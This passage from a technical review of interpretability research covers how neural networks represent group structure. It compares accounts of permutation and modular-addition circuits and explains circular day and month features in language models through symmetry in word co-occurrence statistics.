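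Replacing the ReLU with $|x|$ also lowered the loss, from $2.0\times10^{-6}$ to $3.7\times10^{-13}$ for the five objects and from 0.071 to 0.0045 for the clock. Stander and colleagues thought this "very strange property" counted against matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues explain it more simply. A ReLU computes $(x+|x|)/2$, and in their account the $x/2$ parts cancel when the output layer adds up the units, so switching to $|x|$ just doubles the useful part. Passing these tests is weak evidence for the coset reading, although failure would have been strong evidence against it.

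### The corners of a triangle

Neither reading explains the other's main finding. Matrix multiplication doesn't explain why a unit's input would be constant on cosets, and Stander and colleagues acknowledge that cosets don't explain why a unit would keep to one irrep. For example, the 12 rearrangements of five objects that never mix the first three with the last two form a subgroup. Apart from a constant, the pattern that marks its members combines two irreps, with 56% from the standard irrep and 44% from another.

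Wu and colleagues prove that a set of weights with both properties must have a particular form. They call a set of vectors a $\rho$-set if the matrices of an irrep $\rho$ only rearrange the vectors among themselves. For three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin are a $\rho$-set, because each 2 by 2 matrix of the irrep rotates or reflects the triangle. Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on the rearrangements of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron in those of a network trained on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

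Each hidden unit belongs to a pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$, and all the units for one irrep share a direction $a$. Up to scale, a unit's weights for the inputs $x$ and $y$ and the answer $z$ are

$$b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a,\qquad -a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b',\qquad -b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'.$$

The input weights are the positions of corners along the direction $a$. A triangle has three corners, so the weights take at most three values, such as the 2, 0 and −2 in the example above. Adding up the units for all pairs of corners gives each answer the score

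$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(x)\,Z\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\bigr),$$

where the corners and the direction determine the fixed matrix $Z$. If $Z$ were a multiple of the identity, this would be the score that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. For a triangle whose corners have positions 2, 0 and −2, it is instead

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right answer then scores 4, whichever rearrangements the network is composing. Of the three answers that differ from it by a swap, two score 1 and one scores −2. The two that differ by a rotation each score −2. If $Z$ were twice the identity, the right answer would still score 4, but the three answers that differ by a swap would all score 0.

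This $Z$ equals twice the identity plus a remainder, so the hidden layer's output includes the product $\rho(x)\rho(y)$, and anyone who looks for the product will find it. Removing the product will ruin the network's performance, while removing the remainder will still leave the right answer with the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues reported such results, but the interpretation of Wu and colleagues also predicts them, without requiring any hidden unit to multiply matrices.

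Wu and colleagues tested their interpretation by using it to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. In this network, the correct answer's score beats the next-highest score by the same margin for every input, so the program only has to calculate the margin once. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. The lower bound is the fraction of inputs for which a difference within that limit is too small to change the answer.

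For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for many of the others. A similar program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. This failure is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems, because Wu and colleagues had to fill gaps in the coset reading with worst-case assumptions, some of which they admit may have been too harsh.

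Their own interpretation failed for 45 of the 100 networks, in which the units did not share a direction or some pairs of corners were missing. The failure rate was 48% for four objects and 78% for the even rearrangements of five objects. But every five-object network they examined had units with a single irrep and inputs that were constant on cosets. The networks share these properties of single units but differ in how the units combine.

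The theorem by He and colleagues described earlier supports part of this account, since Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks the same rank-one matrices and the same relation between output and input matrices. But the theorem does not require the vectors to form a finite set, so it does not explain the cosets.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition raises the same problem. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a small transformer to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, where the amount of information taken from each number depends on the inputs, and the other used constant attention, which takes the same amount from both. Both networks learned to arrange the 59 numbers in circles, one for each frequency the network used.

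The network with ordinary attention used the wave algorithm described earlier, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The network with constant attention used what they call the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so finding the line gives the answer. This requires only absolute values, each of which two ReLUs can compute. The clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform.

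The pizza has a weakness. The midpoint between 11 and 5, which also add up to 4, is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 12 and 6, which add up to 6. One circle cannot tell these sums apart. For a frequency with $w=2\pi k/p$, the scores are

$$\text{clock: }\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

On the 12-hour clock, the extra factor is 1 for equal numbers, 0.87 for numbers two hours apart, 0.5 for four hours and 0 for six.

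Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart. The first, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs $a$ and $b$. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. The second, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the vectors for $a$ and $b$. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. Any network that uses only the sum of the two vectors would score 100%, so a high value rules out the clock but doesn't prove that the network uses the pizza.

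They also removed all but one circle from each network. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. A full pizza network compensates for these failures by combining several circles.

With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, because it contains the same wave. Someone who looked only for frequencies, or tried only the clock formula, could easily have mistaken this network for a clock network. Finding irreps in the weights shows which components a network uses, but not how it combines them.

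### One template for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clocks and pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm, much as different machine code can carry out the same program. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, 7 or 11. Each list is a coset, and the only number on both is 7.

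A clock with a prime number of hours has no useful cosets, so the paper defines an approximate coset as the set of numbers at which a unit's response is positive. For example, a wave of frequency 3 on a 12-hour clock is positive at 0, 4 and 8, which form an exact subgroup. On a 13-hour clock it is positive in three roughly evenly spaced clusters: 12, 0 and 1; 4 and 5; and 8 and 9. According to the paper, the number of these sets a network must intersect grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and approximate cosets describe all the architectures it tested.

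This fits the measurements by Zhong and colleagues, because a general template can cover two procedures that score the same sum differently. But part of the agreement is automatic, because any unit that responds to a single wave is positive on evenly spaced clusters, whatever the rest of the network does. The substantial claims are that later layers intersect the clusters and that a few frequencies are enough.

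### From one run to the next

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks trained on similar tasks use the same family of features and the same general method, from strong universality, in which they develop the same particular features and circuits. Their results support only the weak kind. Networks with the same architecture and training data usually learned two irreducible representations (irreps) of the group, and sometimes more, but which ones they learned and in what order varied with the random initialization.

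The choice is not entirely arbitrary. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors in a $\rho$-set, so irreps with small sets are cheaper. For five objects, the smallest sets are:

| Irrep | Size of its matrices | Vectors in the smallest set | Units for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 by 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 by 5 | 6 | 36 |
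| Standard times sign | 4 by 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 by 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 by 6 | 20 | 400 |

They report that this order matches how often each irrep appeared in the 50 runs by Chughtai and colleagues. This order would explain why networks learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign, although the product has the larger margin, and why they never learned the six-dimensional irrep. But the networks had 128 hidden units, and some runs learned the second five-dimensional irrep, so an incomplete circuit must sometimes be good enough.

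The coset measurements show a similar mix of regularity and chance. All the networks that Stander and colleagues trained had a few units for the sign and at least a few for the subgroups that leave one object in place. Many also had units for other subgroups, sometimes only one or two per subgroup.

Architecture can affect which algorithm a network learns as well as which irreps it uses. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that learned the pizza algorithm, which had more constant attention, and networks that learned the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks near the boundary may use one algorithm for some circles and the other for the rest.

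Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. The standard requires the four main directions in the number vectors to be almost pure waves, so networks that narrowly miss it may still use waves.

There is less evidence about regularisation. Wu and colleagues used a different form of weight decay from earlier work, and their networks grokked in about a tenth as many passes through the data, with no significant difference in the final result. For the group of even permutations of five objects, they also doubled the width and almost eliminated weight decay to try to reduce the number of missing pairs of corners, but this made little difference. Neither change was designed to test which irreps appear.

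### Telling two readings apart

Two readings of a network differ only if they predict different results for some measurement. For rearrangements, one could estimate the matrix $Z$ from a network's hidden activity and output weights. A multiple of the identity would support Chughtai and colleagues, and the unequal stretching that a $\rho$-set predicts would support Wu and colleagues. A simpler check is to compare the scores of wrong answers that are each one swap away from the right one, since only Wu and colleagues' reading allows those scores to differ. Such differences are possible in the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, where traces left about 15% of the variance in the scores unexplained. The test would have to cover many networks, because the units often failed to fit together as Wu and colleagues expected.

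A harder test of approximate cosets would use networks that are not already known to use waves. The transformers without circles are good candidates, because they add correctly and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how they do so for future work. If their units respond to scattered sets of numbers instead of evenly spaced clusters, approximate cosets do not describe every solution that training finds.

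## Whether learned features come from the symmetries of the data

The group in modular addition and the grid in a model of a magnet are given as part of the problem, but photographs and sentences have no such given group or grid. Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". To work around this, some theorists invent data with the nested structure that text and images seem to have. Others look for regularities in real text and check whether the hidden features of language models follow them.

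### A grammar with synonyms

A picture of a person contains a face, the face contains eyes, and the eyes contain edges. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built an artificial task with this kind of nesting, which they call the random hierarchy model. Five numbers define it:

- $n_c$ is the number of classes.
- $L$ is the number of levels.
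- $s$ is the number of parts in each feature.
- $v$ is the number of different features at each level.
- $m$ is the number of different ways to build a feature from parts.

To generate an example, one picks a class and then one of its $m$ sets of parts. Each part is itself a feature with $m$ possible sets of smaller parts, so one picks again, and so on for $L$ levels. The result is a string of $d=s^L$ symbols, and a network has to recover the class from this string. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No set of parts belongs to two features, so the $m$ sets for one feature are synonyms, and exchanging one for another never changes the class.

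With $s=2$, $L=3$ and $n_c=v=m=8$, the strings are 8 symbols long and there are about 16.8 million of them. In tests on smaller grammars, networks with one hidden layer had to see a sizeable share of all possible strings before they did even moderately well. Networks with more layers than the grammar has levels needed only about

$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L$$

examples, which here is 4,096, or 0.02% of the total. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, but $m^L$ grows only as a power of it. This advantage depends on learning features. In the lazy regime, deep networks again needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the grammar.

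The formula follows from a counting argument. Because the rules are random, a pair of symbols at a given place is more common in some classes than in others. Pairs that are synonyms are as common as each other in every class, while pairs that are not synonyms almost always differ in frequency. With enough examples, one could therefore find the synonyms by counting.

For one class and one place in the string, there are $m^L$ sequences of choices, spread over $mv$ possible pairs. In the example, 512 sequences over 64 pairs make 8 per pair on average. Chance makes this number vary from pair to pair by about one over its square root, or 35%, and this variation is the signal. A training set of $P$ examples contains each combination of class and pair about $P/(n_cmv)$ times, and the relative error of such a count is about one over its square root. Signal and error are equal when

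$$\frac{P}{n_c\,m\,v}=\frac{m^L}{m\,v},$$

which gives $P=n_c\,m^L$, the same number that Cagnetta and colleagues found by training networks.

Cagnetta and colleagues also exchanged synonyms in the input, measured the resulting change in hidden activity, and divided it by the typical difference in activity between two unrelated inputs. This ratio fell from near 1 towards 0 as the training set grew past $P^*$. From the second layer on, activity was insensitive to exchanges at the lowest level of the grammar, and from the third layer on it was also insensitive to those one level up. For a simplified network that receives only one patch of the input, they showed that a single step of gradient descent produces this insensitivity when the training set reaches $P^*$ examples.

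This is coarse-graining, because each level turns $s$ symbols into one and the string shrinks from 8 symbols to 4, 2 and 1. It is also invariance, because the hidden activity stays the same under changes that don't affect the answer. It does not depend on distance, since fully connected networks, for which the order of the inputs has no meaning, gave similar results. Exchanges of synonyms can be undone, so one could describe them as a group, but the calculation uses only counts and doesn't need a group to be supplied. The labels determine what to discard, and Lin and colleagues found this guidance missing from unsupervised renormalisation.

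Cagnetta and colleagues then chose rules that make every set of parts equally common in every class. Exchanging synonyms still doesn't change the class, so the task keeps its symmetry, but the correlations that would have revealed that symmetry are gone. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing on this task, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly when there were more than two features per level.

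The number of synonyms $m$ and the number of levels $L$ are not known for real data. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues guess three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which predicts that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples. Modern networks need a comparable number, but the range is too wide to test the theory strictly. Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart extended the approach to next-word prediction in 2024, and Alessandro Favero and colleagues extended it to diffusion models in 2025. Favero's group found that generated text and images stay coherent over longer stretches as training proceeds, as expected if networks learn the lower levels of a hierarchy first. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that language models learn simple correlations between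 words before complicated ones.

### Days and months in a circle

Language models contain features that look like those in networks trained on modular addition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and plotted the part of the model's hidden activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months of the year.

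They then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Weekday questions right, out of 49 | Month questions right, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 cannot do the task even though it has the circles. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the hidden activity at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activity at that word with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity at that word with the activity for the other day. The circle therefore carries the information about which day the question mentions.

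They also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", shifted it about as far. Pushing the model's activity halfway to the next day changed the time of day it predicted by about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

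Nothing else Gupta and colleagues tried filled the gaps between days. When a sentence could have meant either of two days, the activity moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, context moved all seven days together and kept their arrangement. In an early layer, small changes near a day had little effect on the output, but changes of the same size between days had a large effect. Part of this pattern comes from the scores for the weekday words themselves. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is compatible with a wave on a seven-hour clock, which has values only at the hours, but not with a feature that varies continuously around the circle. Days are discrete, so the result may not extend to a continuous concept like colour.

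### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Since the months form a circle, one would expect the model to find the answer by rotating around the circle, as in the wave algorithm.

They located the part of the hidden activity that holds the result and copied it from one question to another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February. Some mistakes also fit this account. The model answers "twenty months after October" wrongly, but in 63% of interventions on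 such failed questions, its hidden activity contained the correct sum (30 in this example).

The addition takes place at layer 18, at the last word of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not find the circle of months there, but they did find waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each wave represents the remainder when a number is divided by the wave's period. For 14, the remainder is 0 for period 2, 4 for periods 5 and 10, and 14 for period 20. They had fitted these waves to ordinary sums, but altering them also changed the answers about months, days and hours as predicted. They had to make the changes ten times the natural size of the waves, so these features may not control the answer by themselves.

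Only 28 hidden units, 0.2% of those in the layer's feedforward part, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. Each unit responds to one period and contributes to the wave with that period. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two units for odd and even, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity.

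These results do not contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because changing the month that goes into the addition should change the answer however the model adds. But they undermine the idea that the circle itself performs the calculation. The model uses the group of decimal digits rather than that of the calendar. This has been shown in one model, for questions that count forwards.

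### Peaks that need no arithmetic

Decimal waves are common in language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports them in number embeddings, the lists of values a model first uses to encode each number, and finds that the model's answers depend on such waves. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described language models as representing numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a steady increase.

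In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer networks, and word embeddings from the 2010s. Even without a network, the same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. One likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others.

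A peak does not mean that a network has sorted numbers by their last digit. To see why, give each number from 0 to 99 the single value

$$e=r+Bq,$$

where $r$ is its last digit and $q$ its tens digit. The strength of the wave of period 10 is the same for any $B$. If $B=0.05$, numbers with the same last digit stay close together, and 37 has the value 7.15. If $B=1$, then 37 and 46 both have the value 10, and nothing can tell their last digits apart.

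Fu and colleagues found both situations in networks trained on identical text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a simple classifier that read the last digit from a transformer's embeddings scored 85. With an LSTM, an older kind of network, it scored no better than chance, although the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger. They then replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall. A transformer trained on this text still had the peaks, but the classifier scored no better than chance.

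The peaks therefore come from how often each number occurs, while the usable digits come from how numbers occur with words and with one another. Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues' work among studies that infer modular structure from such peaks. That criticism seems too strong for modular addition, where removing the waves destroyed the network's performance.

### Symmetry in word counts

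The circles of days and months have a more detailed explanation. Word2vec, a simple program from 2013, learns an embedding for each word from the words that appear near it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. Earlier theory, which Karkada and colleagues build on, showed that such programs learn approximately the strongest modes of the table

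$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table unchanged, so its modes are waves, like those of the kernel on a clock face. For example, if each of the four seasons has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.4 with the opposite season, the strongest modes are a sine and a cosine with one cycle a year, both with eigenvalue 1.4. Together they place the seasons at the corners of a square. A wave that alternates from season to season has eigenvalue 0.2, and the remaining mode has the same value for every season.

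In Wikipedia, the entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and $\sigma$ is the distance over which the entries decay, the wave with $n$ cycles a year has the amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2}}$$

in the limit of many equally spaced words. For $\sigma=1$ the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The slowest wave is the strongest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other directions. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve. For the states of the US, it gives patterns that vary slowly across the map.

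Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the word counts and compared the predicted shapes with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with hidden activity in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The predictions matched well for both months and years. The theory usually gets the relative sizes of the waves right but their overall size wrong. It describes word2vec-like programs, so they observed its success with Gemma but did not derive it.

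Karkada and colleagues also set to zero the 144 entries that record how often months occur together. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. They prove that if a hidden variable such as the time of year affects many words, its modes grow stronger in proportion to the number of words, and changing the entries for the months makes little difference.

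This shows that the circle does not depend on direct counts of months, but the experiment did not test whether the circle survives a break in the symmetry. A table of zeros is as symmetrical as the original, and the experiment did not change the hidden variable, which has the symmetry.

### Symmetry as a special case

The rival explanation is that training picks out the strongest statistical patterns in the data, whatever they are. Any table of word counts has modes, but they are waves only if the table has shift symmetry. On this view, symmetry describes the shape of some features but does not produce them.

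Cases where the symmetry fails favour this explanation, because the features there follow the counts and not the ideal symmetry. Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about the two world wars, so the years around them do not follow the general pattern of counts, and the curve of years in the embeddings has kinks at those points. "May" is also a verb, which displaces the month in word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the main directions.

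A network trained on data with circular symmetry may not arrange its features in a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations were arranged in a ring, varying only the number of hidden dimensions. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the learned features formed a circle. With 6 to 10, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own direction.

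The same effect appeared with real text, in an autoencoder that had to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. When the hidden layer was small, the months formed a circle, because correlated words are easier to reconstruct if they share directions. "December", for instance, helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The circle of months disappeared as the hidden layer grew, but the Roman numerals from one to ten stayed in order. Weight decay encouraged correlated words to share directions even in larger networks.

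The statistical explanation also covers cases in which nobody has found a symmetry. Kernel theories start from the power-law spectrum of a data set, whatever produced it. Marchetti and colleagues found that even when the group is known, the strength of each irrep in the encoding affects the order of learning. In the grammar without correlations, a symmetry that could not be detected in the counts did not help the network.

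Co-occurrence cannot explain every circle. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so no two numbers are correlated, and the waves come from the task. Prieto and colleagues describe a second example. They trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for instance), again using each pair only once, and it learned a map of the cities because the task required one. A linear readout fitted to some cities' embeddings predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the embedding directions that encode the coordinates left the network 93% accurate, compared with 98% before, and removing them reduced its accuracy to 22%.

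A circle in a language model could have either origin, or both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of a set of features matches how often they occur together. By that check, the circle of months comes from the statistics of text, which fits the finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama does not use this circle for addition. The origin of the decimal waves is harder to determine, because Fu and colleagues could produce sorted digits either by training on ordinary text or by training only on addition problems with numbers long enough to need several tokens.

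Symmetry still helps explain the learned features for months, years and maps, because it lets researchers replace a whole table of counts with one measured distance and predict the shape of the features from it. It has not yet done the same for hierarchical concepts, such as animals and their species. Karkada and colleagues note that how language models arrange such concepts remains unexplained. The random hierarchy model has the right kind of structure, but its synonyms are exactly interchangeable, which words in real text seldom are.
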